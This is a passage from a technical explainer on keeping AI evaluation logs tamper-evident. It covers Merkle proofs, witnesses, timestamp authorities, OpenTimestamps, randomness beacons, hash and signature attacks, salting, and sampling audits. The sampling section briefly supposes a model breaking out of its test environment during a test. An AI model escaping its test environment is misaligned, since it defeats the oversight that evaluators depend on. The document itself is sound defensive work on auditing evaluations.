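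If the last result equals the published root, transcript 300 was in the tree at that position. The proof is 10 × 32 = 320 bytes. It grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log of a million attempts needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The regulator never sees the other 1,023 transcripts, but it does receive the leaf hash of transcript 301. If that transcript is very short and the developer hasn't salted the leaves, the regulator could guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. This kind of tree has no equally short proof that something is absent, so a checker has to go through every entry to confirm that the log contains no attempt on a particular task.

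### A consistency proof between two roots

Now suppose that the developer publishes one root after 768 attempts, R₇₆₈, and another at the end, R₁₀₂₄. The regulator wants to know whether the final log still starts with the same 768 transcripts. The developer answers with a consistency proof, which here consists of three hashes:

- P, the hash of the subtree over transcripts 0–511
- Q, the hash of the subtree over transcripts 512–767
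- S, the hash of the subtree over transcripts 768–1,023

The regulator checks two equations:

R₇₆₈ = H(0x01 || P || Q)

R₁₀₂₄ = H(0x01 || P || H(0x01 || Q || S))

The same P and Q appear in both equations. If the developer had altered any of the first 768 transcripts between the two publications, P or Q would have changed, and no single pair of values could satisfy both without a collision. The proof is 96 bytes long, and the regulator can check it without any transcripts. Proofs for other sizes may be longer, but for a log of n entries they never exceed ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 11 for this test.

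The regulator must have kept R₇₆₈, since a developer that can choose both roots afterwards can choose two that are consistent. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a blog post on these structures, notes that a log's keeper might be tempted to leave a record out, or to add it and later remove it. A consistency proof rules out later removal for anyone who kept an earlier root, but it cannot show whether a record was left out in the first place.

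### From untrusted loggers to public logs

Merkle trees were already familiar in 2009, but according to Crosby and Wallach, earlier designs relied on a trusted author to sign the data. They considered the case where the party that writes and signs the log is itself the suspect. Such a party can sign a series of roots that are each valid but contradict one another about the past. Their design therefore requires two kinds of proof, one that an entry is in the log and one that each new version extends the last, and keeps both short enough for outsiders to request routinely. On a single processor core, the prototype handled 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 with the signing moved elsewhere. Either rate is far more than a test with 1,024 attempts needs.

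These logs work only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows in advance that nobody will audit a particular entry or root can tamper with it freely. They therefore assume several auditors, at least one of whom is incorruptible.

Certificate Transparency applies the idea to the web. A certificate authority signs the certificate that a browser uses to recognise a website. If an authority issues a certificate for someone's site to an impostor, the site's owner may never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public Merkle-tree logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without this promise. Monitors, which are site owners or services acting for them, check new entries for certificates the owners did not request. Laurie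 and colleagues describe their tree as essentially Crosby and Wallach's, with a different treatment of trees that are not full.

They also note that the mechanism could log any kind of data, so a developer could put evaluation records in a similar log. However, a site owner can recognise a certificate it never ordered, while an outsider reading a public list of transcript hashes cannot tell a good entry from a bad one. The outsider can confirm only that entries are added and never changed, so someone with access to the transcripts still has to read them. The developer also needs a reason to use the log. Browsers provide one for certificates, and a regulator could provide one for evaluations by accepting only results that come with an inclusion proof against a root published on the day of the test.

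### Split views and witnesses

A developer can pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two logs. Suppose tree X contains the 1,024 real transcripts, and tree Y is the same except that the developer has replaced thirty transcripts that showed a dangerous skill. The developer gives the roots of X to its outside auditor and the roots of Y to the regulator. Each receives valid inclusion proofs and, as the logs grow, valid consistency proofs. This is called a split view, and neither recipient can detect it alone.

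The recipients can discover the deception by comparing the roots they were given. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the developer, prove the deception, and the developer cannot deny having signed them. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, the recipients can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the developer will not be able to produce.

However, someone has to arrange the comparison. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade their audits by showing different views to different people, and that each log is therefore a trusted third party. They mention "gossip", in which clients exchange the roots they have seen, but leave it undefined. Crosby and Wallach want either everyone who receives a root to pass it to auditors immediately, or the log's keeper to publish each root where all auditors will see the same one.

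Witnesses automate the comparison. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it signed for a given log. When the developer presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old one and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. An honest witness that has signed a root of X will never sign a conflicting root of Y, because there is no valid consistency proof between the two roots.

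The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require signatures from t of them. Any two groups of t witnesses have at least 2t − n members in common, and all of these would have to sign both views. With five witnesses, a single dishonest witness could make a split view possible if the threshold is three, but it would take three dishonest witnesses if the threshold is four. However, with a threshold of four, two witnesses being offline at the same time would stop the developer from publishing any root. All readers must also use the same list of witnesses, or the developer could satisfy each reader with a different group.

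The main advantage of witnesses for AI evaluations is confidentiality. A witness receives only roots and a few hashes, so a developer can use competitors, universities or foreign regulators as witnesses without showing them any transcripts, although they will learn how many entries the log has and when it grows. Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early, related scheme in which machines regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs. Rival AI developers could do the same with the roots of their evaluation logs, so that each holds anchors for the others.

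Witnesses tie the developer to one version of a named log, but the developer can still run a second log under another name and show that one to the regulator. The regulator should therefore record which log it will rely on, and who the witnesses are, before the first attempt.

### Entries acknowledged before they are stored

When a harness sends an entry to its log, the logging software often confirms it while it is still only in the computer's memory, because writing to disk is slow. If the machine then crashes, the entry is lost, and the surviving log is still a valid chain that ends a little earlier. In a test of an AI agent, the lost entries might well be the important ones, since the agent's own commands may have caused the crash.

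Beshane measured the overhead of waiting for entries to reach the disk. The prototype gives the caller a signed receipt for each entry that records whether the entry had reached the disk. The table shows results from one Apple laptop chip with four parallel workers.

| When the caller gets the receipt | Median delay | Entries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the entry is safely on disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
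| After the entry is safely on disk | 16 ms | About 242 |

With eight workers, the rate stayed about the same and the delay doubled to 32 ms, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. These figures come from a single machine and would differ on other disks.

An evaluation can accept a slowdown of more than a hundredfold, though a service that answers thousands of requests a second might not. If each of the 1,024 attempts produces 200 entries, writing all 204,800 to disk at 242 a second takes about 14 minutes over the whole test. A model often takes seconds over each step, so a few extra milliseconds will hardly be noticeable. Harnesses that test agents should therefore wait for the disk. An outside evaluator who keeps a receipt can also demand the matching entry after the run, as with a small anchor.

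Developers also have to decide what happens when a write fails. Beshane's prototype stops, because carrying on would leave a gap in the numbering, whereas waxseal never blocks the agent it is recording. It counts the entries it failed to store and reports the number separately from the chain check result, because the check cannot detect them. Its report also distinguishes a count of zero from a missing count. Letting the agent continue makes sense for a product in daily use, but in a safety test an attempt with missing entries is poor evidence, and the harness should stop it or mark it as incomplete.

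Parallel attempts can also split the chain. If two processes read the same latest hash and each adds an entry after it, the chain forks, and an honest log looks like a manipulated one. Both waxseal and Beshane's prototype prevent this by letting only one process write at a time. El Khatabi sorts the leaf hashes before building the tree, so the order of entries within a batch doesn't matter, but the batch then has no consistency proofs, and nobody can check partway through that entries have only been added. For the 256-task test, it would be simpler to give each transcript its own chain and add the final hashes to a single tree as the attempts finish.

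### Format changes that make honest records fail

Log formats change as software develops, and a checker built for the new format may reject unaltered old entries. waxseal's documentation describes two incidents that prompted its design. In the first, a production system began to include more fields in each hash without recording which version of the format an entry used. Every older entry then failed verification, which looked like mass tampering. In the second, in August 2026, a tool called beads, which gives AI agents a long-term memory, shipped a database change by accident. When its developers went back to the previous version, it would not open the changed database, and the only workaround disabled the safety checks entirely. The account comes from a project that is promoting its own solution, and it does not identify the production system. Still, the first failure follows from how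 hashes work and would affect any log whose checker recomputes old hashes under new rules.

waxseal's remedy is to store with each entry a hash of the description of its format. If the checker does not know that format, it reports the entry as unverifiable, which is a separate result from tampered. El Khatabi's draft also guards against harmless rewriting, such as 1 becoming 1.0, by requiring the log's software to hash exactly the bytes it received. Any change to the format that affects the hashed bytes needs a new identifier.

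The same precautions apply to evaluation logs. Opening an old Inspect log in a newer version and resaving it could change its bytes even if the scores stay the same. The developer should keep the original file, store any converted copy beside it, and archive the version of the checker that worked on the day of the test. Replacing the hash function takes more work because RFC 9162 does not allow a log to switch functions partway through its life. If SHA-256 became unsafe, the operator would have to freeze the old log and start a new one.

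## Third-party timestamps and how long they stay valid

A hash-chained log fixes the order of its entries but not their dates. The harness timestamps each entry using a clock the developer controls. In November, an engineer could set a test machine's clock back to 1 March, run the harness again and sign the new log. The entries, files and signature would all be dated March, and every hash would match. Nobody could tell from the files that the log was made in November, so someone outside the developer's control has to supply the date.

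### Signed tokens from a timestamp authority

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual procedure, also known as RFC 3161. It relies on a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs hashes together with the current time. Suppose that the developer wants to date the root of the Merkle tree over its 1,024 transcripts:

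1. The developer sends the authority the 32-byte root, the name of the hash function and a nonce, which is a large random number for this request only.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It should refuse a function that it knows to be weak.
3. The authority writes a token that contains the root, the time, the nonce, a unique serial number and an identifier of the policy it works under. It signs the token with a private key that it uses only for timestamps.
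4. The developer checks the root, the nonce and the signature, and stores the token with the record. A wrong nonce would mean that someone had intercepted the request and sent back an old reply.
5. In November, the regulator recomputes the root from the transcripts, compares it with the root in the token and verifies the signature. To do so it uses the authority's certificate, which ties the public key to the authority's name, and it looks up whether the authority has revoked that certificate.

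The authority never receives the transcripts, and the standard forbids it from examining the hash beyond checking its length. It therefore can't leak the transcripts, but it also can't confirm what they contain.

The token does not name the requester either. Anyone who learns the root can get a token for it, so the developer should sign the root first and have the signature stamped. Adams and colleagues recommend getting the stamp within minutes or hours of signing. If someone later steals the developer's key, a checker can tell that the signature came before the theft. Adams and colleagues also warn that anyone who sees the same hash in two tokens can infer that both probably cover the same data. A developer that has the hash of an unreleased model stamped before each of several tests can avoid this by adding a fresh salt each time.

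A token can include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 17:05:00 and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token between 17:04:59 and 17:05:01. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, a checker can tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, which is two seconds if both are accurate to one second.

The regulator has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of the private key. The standard requires a trustworthy source of time but leaves the rest of the authority's security to the authority's own published policy. A dishonest employee with access to the key could sign a token in November with a March date, and it would look the same as a genuine one. The standard also allows an organisation to run an authority for internal use, but outsiders have no more reason to trust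 a token from the developer's own authority than to trust the developer's clock. Using two unrelated authorities takes one extra request, and a false date would then require both to cheat.

### Linked tokens

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta (1991) proposed a way to stop even the issuer from backdating. The timestamping service puts the requests of all its customers into a single hash chain. In simplified form, if request n has the hash hₙ and arrives at time tₙ, the service computes

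Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁ || hₙ || tₙ)

and gives the customer a token with these values. Suppose that the developer's root arrives just after a bank's contract and just before a page from a laboratory's notebook. If the service later put a different root in that position, the laboratory's token and all later ones would no longer match the chain, and the service can't alter tokens that its customers already hold. In the original scheme, it also tells each customer who made the next request, so a doubter can ask the neighbours for their tokens.

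The customers could still all be colluding with the service, or have lost their tokens, so the service regularly publishes its latest link where many people will see and keep it. Surety, which opened the first commercial service of this kind in January 1995, published its links in a newspaper. Once a link is in print, changing any earlier token causes a mismatch.

Until the next publication, the service can rewrite the newest part of the chain or show different versions to different customers. A sceptic who trusts only a weekly newspaper can therefore place a token within a week, but must trust the service for the day and hour. Busy services also lose the order of requests made within a short interval, because they collect those requests in a Merkle tree, add only its root to the chain and give every request the same time.

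### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps, a free system that Peter Todd announced in 2016, uses Bitcoin in place of a newspaper. Bitcoin stores its transactions in blocks, each with a short header that includes the hash of the previous header and a Merkle root of the block's transactions. Computers around the world, called miners, compete to find a header with an unusually low hash, which takes an enormous number of attempts.

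The developer's software appends a random 128-bit value to the file's hash, hashes the result and sends this new hash to several calendar servers. Each calendar server combines many users' hashes in a Merkle tree and pays for a Bitcoin transaction that contains the root. The developer later downloads the finished proof, which lists the hashing steps that lead from the file to a block header. A regulator repeats the steps and compares the result with the header in its own copy of the blockchain.

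To backdate a file to March, an attacker would have to rebuild a March block and every block since, and overtake the real chain while miners were still extending it. This would take more computing power than the rest of the network combined. A calendar server cannot forge a date, but it can fail to submit a hash. The developer should check that each proof is complete, because an incomplete one contains only the server operator's promise to submit the hash.

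The dates are imprecise because miners set them. Bitcoin's rules allow a block time up to two hours ahead of the real time, and a block can have an earlier time than the block before it.

| | RFC 3161 token | Linked token | OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a checker must trust | The authority's honesty, clock and key | The published links, and the service's clock between publications | That no attacker can outpace Bitcoin's miners |
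| Precision | Often a second or better | The publication interval, or finer if the checker trusts the service | A few hours |
| Cost | Free or a small fee | Usually a fee | Free |
| Delay | Seconds | Seconds for the token, days for the next publication | Usually hours |

A developer can timestamp the same root with both an RFC 3161 token and an OpenTimestamps proof. The token gives a precise time, and the proof shows that the root existed within a day of that time, so the authority did not invent the date months later. Together they take up a few kilobytes.

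### Proving that a record is not older than it seems

A timestamp shows that data existed no later than a certain time, but the data may be much older. Suppose a regulator asks a developer for a new test after the developer has updated its model. The developer could change the model's name in last year's transcripts and have them timestamped. The timestamp token would be genuine and would correctly show that the edited transcripts existed by the time they were stamped.

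To rule this out, the record has to depend on a value that nobody could have known earlier. Randomness beacons publish a new random value at regular intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built one that produces 512 bits every minute. The hash of a new Bitcoin block also works, because no one can predict it. If the value was published at time b, and a token over the record gives the time t with accuracy a, someone completed the record between b and t + a.

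Writing the value at the top of the log is not enough, because the developer could paste old transcripts underneath and hash everything together. Adding the value to each prompt helps a little, but a search-and-replace could insert it into an old transcript. It is better to generate part of each task from the value, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem or the data files in a programming task. The model's work then depends on the value at many points, and an old transcript won't fit the new task. Using the value only to shuffle the 256 tasks would achieve little, because the developer could run them all in advance and sort the transcripts afterwards. However, changing the tasks makes scores from different runs harder to compare.

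The table applies this to the 256-task test, which in this example takes one working day.

| Time on 1 March | Step | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | The authority stamps the manifest's root, R | The manifest existed by 08:50 |
| 09:00 | The beacon publishes B, and the harness generates task details from H(B \|\| R) | No attempt on these tasks began before 09:00 |
| Hourly from 10:00 to 17:00 | The authority stamps the log's latest root | Nobody has changed earlier entries since that hour |
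| 17:05 | The authority stamps the final root, together with the number of entries | The whole record existed by 17:05 |

The first two rows together prove that the developer fixed the grading code and the method for generating tasks before it saw any results. The manifest should also name the beacon and the exact minute in advance. Otherwise the developer could watch the beacon and start when a value happened to produce easy tasks. The signature in the manifest's token is also unpredictable, but it is a poor substitute for the beacon because the developer could request many tokens and keep the one that gave the easiest tasks.

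If the developer leaves out the hourly stamps, the record still falls between 09:00 and 17:05, but an engineer can rewrite a transcript from 09:30 for the next seven and a half hours. If the first stamp comes on 8 March, the engineer has a week to rewrite it. If the developer also leaves out the beacon value, the transcripts could date from any time before 8 March. Stamping after every attempt would reduce the time available for rewriting to minutes, although a free authority may limit the number of requests.

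### Expired certificates and stolen keys

A timestamping authority's certificate lasts only a few years. Old tokens can still be correct after it expires, but they are harder to check because authorities often stop publishing revocation data for expired certificates. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) therefore requires whoever keeps a timestamp to preserve the certificates and revocation data needed to verify it.

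An authority can also revoke a certificate before it expires. Under RFC 3161, the effect on existing tokens depends on the reason that the authority gives:

- If it has retired or replaced the key, tokens from before the revocation stay valid.
- If someone has stolen the key, no token signed with it is trustworthy any longer, because the thief can sign any past date.
- If the authority gives no reason, all the tokens become invalid.

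A developer can therefore lose good evidence because someone stole the authority's signing key in 2029 or because a clerk left a field blank. Adams and colleagues suggest two remedies for theft. The authority can keep a record of every token it issued, which may help separate genuine tokens from forged ones, or the developer can get a second token from another authority at the outset.

### Attacks on signatures

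Breaking a signature algorithm has the same effect as stealing every key used with it. Cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA, because a large enough one could run Shor's algorithm, which calculates the private key from the public key. Anyone with such a machine could forge a token with any date from any authority that used these schemes.

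Hashes are much less exposed to quantum attacks. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash, reduces the work from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far out of reach. A quantum search for collisions would take about 2⁸⁵ steps in theory, but it would also need an impractical amount of quantum memory. Published links and Bitcoin proofs depend on hashes, so they would still be useful as evidence of dates. Bitcoin owners use elliptic-curve signatures to spend their coins, so a quantum attacker might steal coins, but breaking those signatures would not let the attacker insert a new root into a block from March.

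The danger to signatures became more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

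The companies have not named the algorithms. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) quotes Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as understanding that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system. The advance is in classical cryptanalysis, so an attack would not need a quantum computer. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common form of ECDSA. Google doesn't mention the discoveries, so its choice is only a hint about which algorithm is weak. The change applies to website certificates, so a timestamp authority could keep using P-256 after that date.

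A developer whose timestamp tokens are signed with RSA or ECDSA therefore can't be sure how long they will remain hard to forge. The developer can protect them cheaply by timestamping them with OpenTimestamps now. If someone learns to forge the authority's signatures in 2028, the Bitcoin proof will still show that these tokens existed in 2026.

New signature algorithms will not end the problem, so a record that has to last for decades should not depend on only one, however new. Anthropic's Claude has found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's replacement signature standards, though The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes the attack as far from practical. HAWK is a candidate for a future NIST signature standard, and its designers offered a reduced version, HAWK-256, as a challenge. Claude Mythos Preview found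 an attack that recovers a HAWK-256 private key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The attack affects no system in actual use.

### Attacks on hashes

In February 2017, researchers at Google and at CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Finding them took more than nine quintillion SHA-1 computations. The pair was the first practical collision for SHA-1, which people had used for over twenty years.

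A SHA-1 timestamp that predates the collision can still be trustworthy. Suppose a company timestamped the SHA-1 hash of a test log in 2010. Matching a different log to that hash today would take a second-preimage attack, which no one has achieved for SHA-1. If no one could produce collisions in 2010, the company also could not have prepared two logs with the same hash in advance, so the token is still good evidence. A SHA-1 token from 2018 is much weaker evidence, because by then a company with enough money could have prepared such a pair.

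Collisions can also undermine the signatures on tokens, because a signer normally signs a hash of the message. Around 2010 the spying program Flame spread through an Iranian government network disguised as a Windows update. Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026) explains that Flame's makers used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate for their fake update server. Researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004, but Microsoft still relied on MD5 years later. An attacker could try something similar against a timestamp authority that used a weak hash function. They would prepare a request so that the real token had the same hash as one with a false date. They would have to predict the token's serial number and time, which makes the attack harder but not necessarily impossible. A developer should therefore check the hash function in the authority's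 signatures as well as the one in the request.

SHA-256 is much more secure. It processes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The collision record stood at 31 steps from 2013 until 2026, when *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 37. The attack is theoretical because, although it takes less computation than the general method, it still takes too much to carry out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the first practical attack on 35 steps in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. They also tried 38 steps, but the probability of success was too low for an effective attack. Another method, posted in June 2026, reached 39 steps of the related function SHA-512 but did not work on 39 steps of SHA-256.

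That leaves at least 25 steps that published collision attacks have not covered, and each extra step tends to be harder than the last. Still, the record rose by six steps in one year after more than a decade without progress, and both teams used automated search tools. AI models might speed up such searches. So far, the AI-assisted attacks made public in 2026 concern signatures, encryption and the mathematics behind them. SC Media also reports an attack on AES-128, a standard cipher, that runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one, but it breaks only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs an impractical amount of data.

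The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI does not mention hash functions, but it offers some indirect reassurance about SHA-256. One of the NIST standards it describes as unaffected, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from a hash function, and SHA-256 is one of the options. The reassurance is weaker for collisions, because SLH-DSA remains secure even if someone can find them. As of early December 2026, nothing public suggests that anyone can find a collision in the full SHA-256. A cautious developer can still list a second hash of each file in the manifest, using SHA-3, which has a quite different design. To swap a file, a cheat would then need two versions that collide under both functions.

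### Renewing old tokens

RFC 4998, by Gondrom and colleagues, defines a standard way to keep timestamps valid for decades. The owner gets a new timestamp over the old one before the old one fails. The standard has two procedures for this, depending on what is about to fail.

Timestamp renewal is used when a certificate is close to expiry or a signature algorithm is becoming weak. The owner hashes the old token, T₁, and has an authority timestamp the hash, which produces a new token, T₂. This requires only the old token. Suppose T₁ was issued in 2026 and T₂ in 2027, when nobody could yet forge T₁. T₂ then shows that T₁ is genuine, so T₁ still dates the record to 2026. One new token can cover thousands of old ones through a Merkle tree.

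Hash-tree renewal is for a hash function that is becoming weak. Here the owner needs the original files. For each file d with its earlier timestamps c, the owner chooses a new hash function H′ and computes

h′ = H′(H′(d) || H′(c))

The owner then builds a new tree over these values and has its root timestamped. The hash of d has to be new because the old one would no longer reliably identify the file's contents. Including c links the file to its earlier dates.

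The table gives a possible history for the test record.

| Year | What happens | The developer's response | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The test takes place | Has the SHA-256 root stamped (T₁) | All the files |
| 2027 | The authority changes to a post-quantum signature | Has T₁ stamped (T₂) | T₁ |
| 2034 | The certificate behind T₂ is about to expire | Has T₂ stamped (T₃) | T₂ |
| 2040 | Researchers come close to a SHA-256 collision | Hashes everything with H′ and has the new root stamped (T₄) | All the files and tokens |

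A regulator who examines the record in 2045 checks that T₄ is valid now, that T₃ was still valid when the authority issued T₄, and so on back to T₁. A late renewal breaks the chain, because if attackers could already forge T₁ when the developer obtained T₂, T₂ may cover a forgery.

The owner may not know when that point arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates, and others may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. A checker may therefore never learn when forgery became possible. Because a method might turn out to have been insecure before the public knew, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two separate sets of timestamps, with different hash functions, authorities and signature algorithms. Software for both kinds of renewal already exists, for instance in the free cryptography library Bouncy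 Castle, where *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents the functions. But often nobody has the job of watching for weaknesses and renewing in time, and this work is easy to neglect once the team that ran the test has moved on.

### Lost files and salts

A timestamp is useful only while the data behind it survive, because nobody can rebuild a transcript from the 32-byte hash in the token. The data must also stay intact, since a single bit that flips on an ageing disk causes the same mismatch as a deliberate edit. The developer should store copies in several places and periodically recheck them against the manifest, so that it can replace a damaged copy while a good one still exists.

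Losing one transcript out of 1,024 does not affect the proofs for the others, as long as the developer has kept the tree's hashes. The weights are the files most likely to go missing, since a company may delete an old one-terabyte model to save space. The manifest would still contain the model's hash, but nobody could run the model again or rehash its weights for a hash-tree renewal.

Salts are easier to lose because they are tiny and often sit in a separate file. Without the salt, a checker can't verify a commitment even if the data survive. Encryption keys cause a similar problem. Gondrom and colleagues warn that a timestamp over an encrypted file may not prove what the unencrypted file contained, because someone might choose a different key or algorithm that decrypts it to something else. It is safer to hash and timestamp the unencrypted transcript with a salt, and to encrypt only the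 stored copy. Backups of the salts also need protection, because a leaked salt makes a committed score easy to guess.

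## Proving parts of a record without revealing the rest

A developer may be willing to show an auditor only some of its 1,024 transcripts, because others may contain working attack code or tasks it wants to reuse. With a Merkle tree, it can disclose a few transcripts and prove that they belong under the published root. The rest stay confidential only if their hashes don't reveal their contents.

### Guessing what lies behind a hash

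A bare hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the file. Single results are even easier to guess than the total score, which has 1,025 possible values. An entry containing only a task number, an attempt number and the word "pass" or "fail" has two possible versions. If it also gives the finishing time to the millisecond, it has about 173 million for a given day. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in about a fifth of a second.

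Long transcripts are much harder to guess, but people can still use a bare hash to confirm a suspicion. Someone who receives a leaked transcript can hash it to check whether it is genuine. If a developer tests another company's published model under a code name, anyone can download the likely models and compare their hashes with the one in the manifest.

A salt prevents this, as it does in a commitment. The leaf for transcript i becomes

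H(0x00 || saltᵢ || transcriptᵢ)

*RFC 9901*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, lets the holder of signed data, such as a digital identity document, reveal some fields and withhold others. It recommends at least 128 random bits for each salt.

The standard also requires a new salt for every field. Suppose the developer publishes a hash of each of the 1,024 results, pass or fail, and uses one salt for all of them. All passes then have one hash and all fails have another. An outsider who counts 700 copies of one hash and 324 of the other knows that the score is either 68% or 32%. Once the developer opens one result, the outsider knows which score is correct and has the salt needed to guess any other short entry in the log.

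Separate 256-bit salts for the whole test take up 32 KB. The developer can instead derive the salts from a single secret key K, as saltᵢ = MAC(K, i), and back up only K. Disclosing one salt reveals neither K nor the other salts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar method for encryption keys. The system logs the actions of AI agents and encrypts each one under its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys. It derives these keys from a batch key, and an auditor who obtains the batch key, for instance through a subpoena, can read the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore describe the method as suitable only for cooperative audits.

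Designs for agent logs differ in whether they salt their entries. *MemMark* (2026), a scheme for tracing what AI agents store in long-term memory, includes a fresh random value in each commitment before building the Merkle tree. The *Agent Flight Recorder* design keeps an unsalted hash of each action's plaintext in the log, so encryption would not protect an action that is easy to guess. El Khatabi's draft for sensor logs also uses unsalted leaves. It publishes a root for each batch of records, and the root of a batch with one record is that record's hash, so an operator can expose a guessable reading without disclosing any records.

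### Salts that come from a clock

Salts also fail if someone can reproduce the random numbers. A discovery in October 2026 shows how few possible values an apparently random number may have. The US elliptic-curve standards adopted in 2000 include the 20-byte seeds from which the designers derived the curves. The NSA supplied these seeds without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had hashed a joke about deserving a pay rise.

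The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a program that reproduces them. The P-256 seed appears when the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

A 20-byte value has 2¹⁶⁰ possibilities, but the two years in question contain only about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could also choose among the first 16 suitable seeds from each starting time, Valsorda calculates that it had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion possibilities. The seeds didn't need to be hard to guess, since they were never secret, and having so few choices left the NSA little room to select one with a hidden weakness.

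The same method would be unsafe for salts. Suppose a harness starts such a generator from the clock time, in whole seconds, at some point on 1 March. An attacker tries all 86,400 possible starting times, computes the first salt for each and hashes it with "pass" and with "fail". After at most 172,800 hashes, the attacker finds one that matches the first entry and can use the generator to produce the other 1,023 salts. Starting from the time in microseconds would delay the attacker by about three minutes.

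The curve seeds were public for 26 years before anyone found the pattern, so a developer cannot judge salts by whether they look random. Salts should come from the operating system's cryptographic generator. Python's standard *random* module is unsuitable even with a good starting value, because anyone who sees 78 consecutive 256-bit salts from it can calculate the rest, and an auditor could easily receive that many. Weak salts harm the developer and anyone whose information is in the unopened transcripts. They don't help the developer cheat, because it still can't find a second transcript with the same hash.

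### Opening a random sample

Suppose that an auditor has time to read 100 of the 1,024 transcripts. The two sides proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes the root and the number of entries, and has both timestamped.
2. The auditor picks 100 positions at random. To show outsiders that nobody chose convenient ones, the auditor can derive them from a randomness beacon's first value after the timestamp.
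3. The developer discloses those transcripts, their salts and an inclusion proof for each.
4. The auditor recomputes every leaf and follows each proof to the root.
5. The auditor compares the contents of the transcripts with other evidence of what happened.

The developer must commit to the root before learning which 100 transcripts will be checked. Otherwise, it could leave those alone and alter any of the others. Recomputing the hashes is also necessary. The IETF warns about software that reads disclosed values without checking them against the signed hashes. Such software would accept whatever the developer sent.

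The chance of catching alterations depends on how many there are. If k of N transcripts are altered and the auditor opens n, the chance that the sample misses them all is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 1,024, k = 40 and n = 100, this is about 1.5%.

| Altered transcripts out of 1,024 | Chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one |
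|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 29 | 95% |
| 40 | 98.5% |

If all 100 transcripts are sound, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 29 of the 1,024 are altered, and so that the published score is off by less than three percentage points. A sample is much less useful when a single event matters, such as one attempt in which the model broke out of its test environment. The developer could alter that one transcript and have a 90% chance of not being caught. In that case, the auditor should read every attempt at the relevant tasks.

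The table also assumes that the auditor recognises an altered transcript on reading it. The root doesn't help detect changes made before the harness hashed the transcripts, so the auditor has to compare them with a record of the run that the harness did not write, such as the request log of the server that ran the model. The auditor can also rerun the grading code on each transcript and check the task text against the manifest. If 40 transcripts are altered and these checks expose only half of the altered ones the auditor reads, the chance of catching at least one falls from 98.5% to about 87%.

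When the developer says a requested transcript is lost, the auditor should count it as a failed check. Otherwise, the developer could hide transcripts that would expose it by claiming they were lost. El Khatabi's draft similarly requires the checking software to report a failure when a promised record is missing. Omissions are also easy to miss when someone passes the evidence on, because under the IETF standard, a person forwarding disclosed fields can remove some of them and the rest will still verify. The auditor's report should therefore list all 100 requested positions.

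The draft's example shows how little an auditor can honestly report. A customer disputes a shipment months after a factory logged its sensor readings, and the factory opens two batches from that day. The auditor can confirm that the readings match the log and that the log existed by the time on the timestamp, but can't say anything about the unopened batches or tell whether the readings were true or whether the factory kept another log. The factory also has to disclose unrelated readings, because the draft's method opens whole batches. A developer can avoid disclosing unrelated records by using inclusion proofs for single transcripts.

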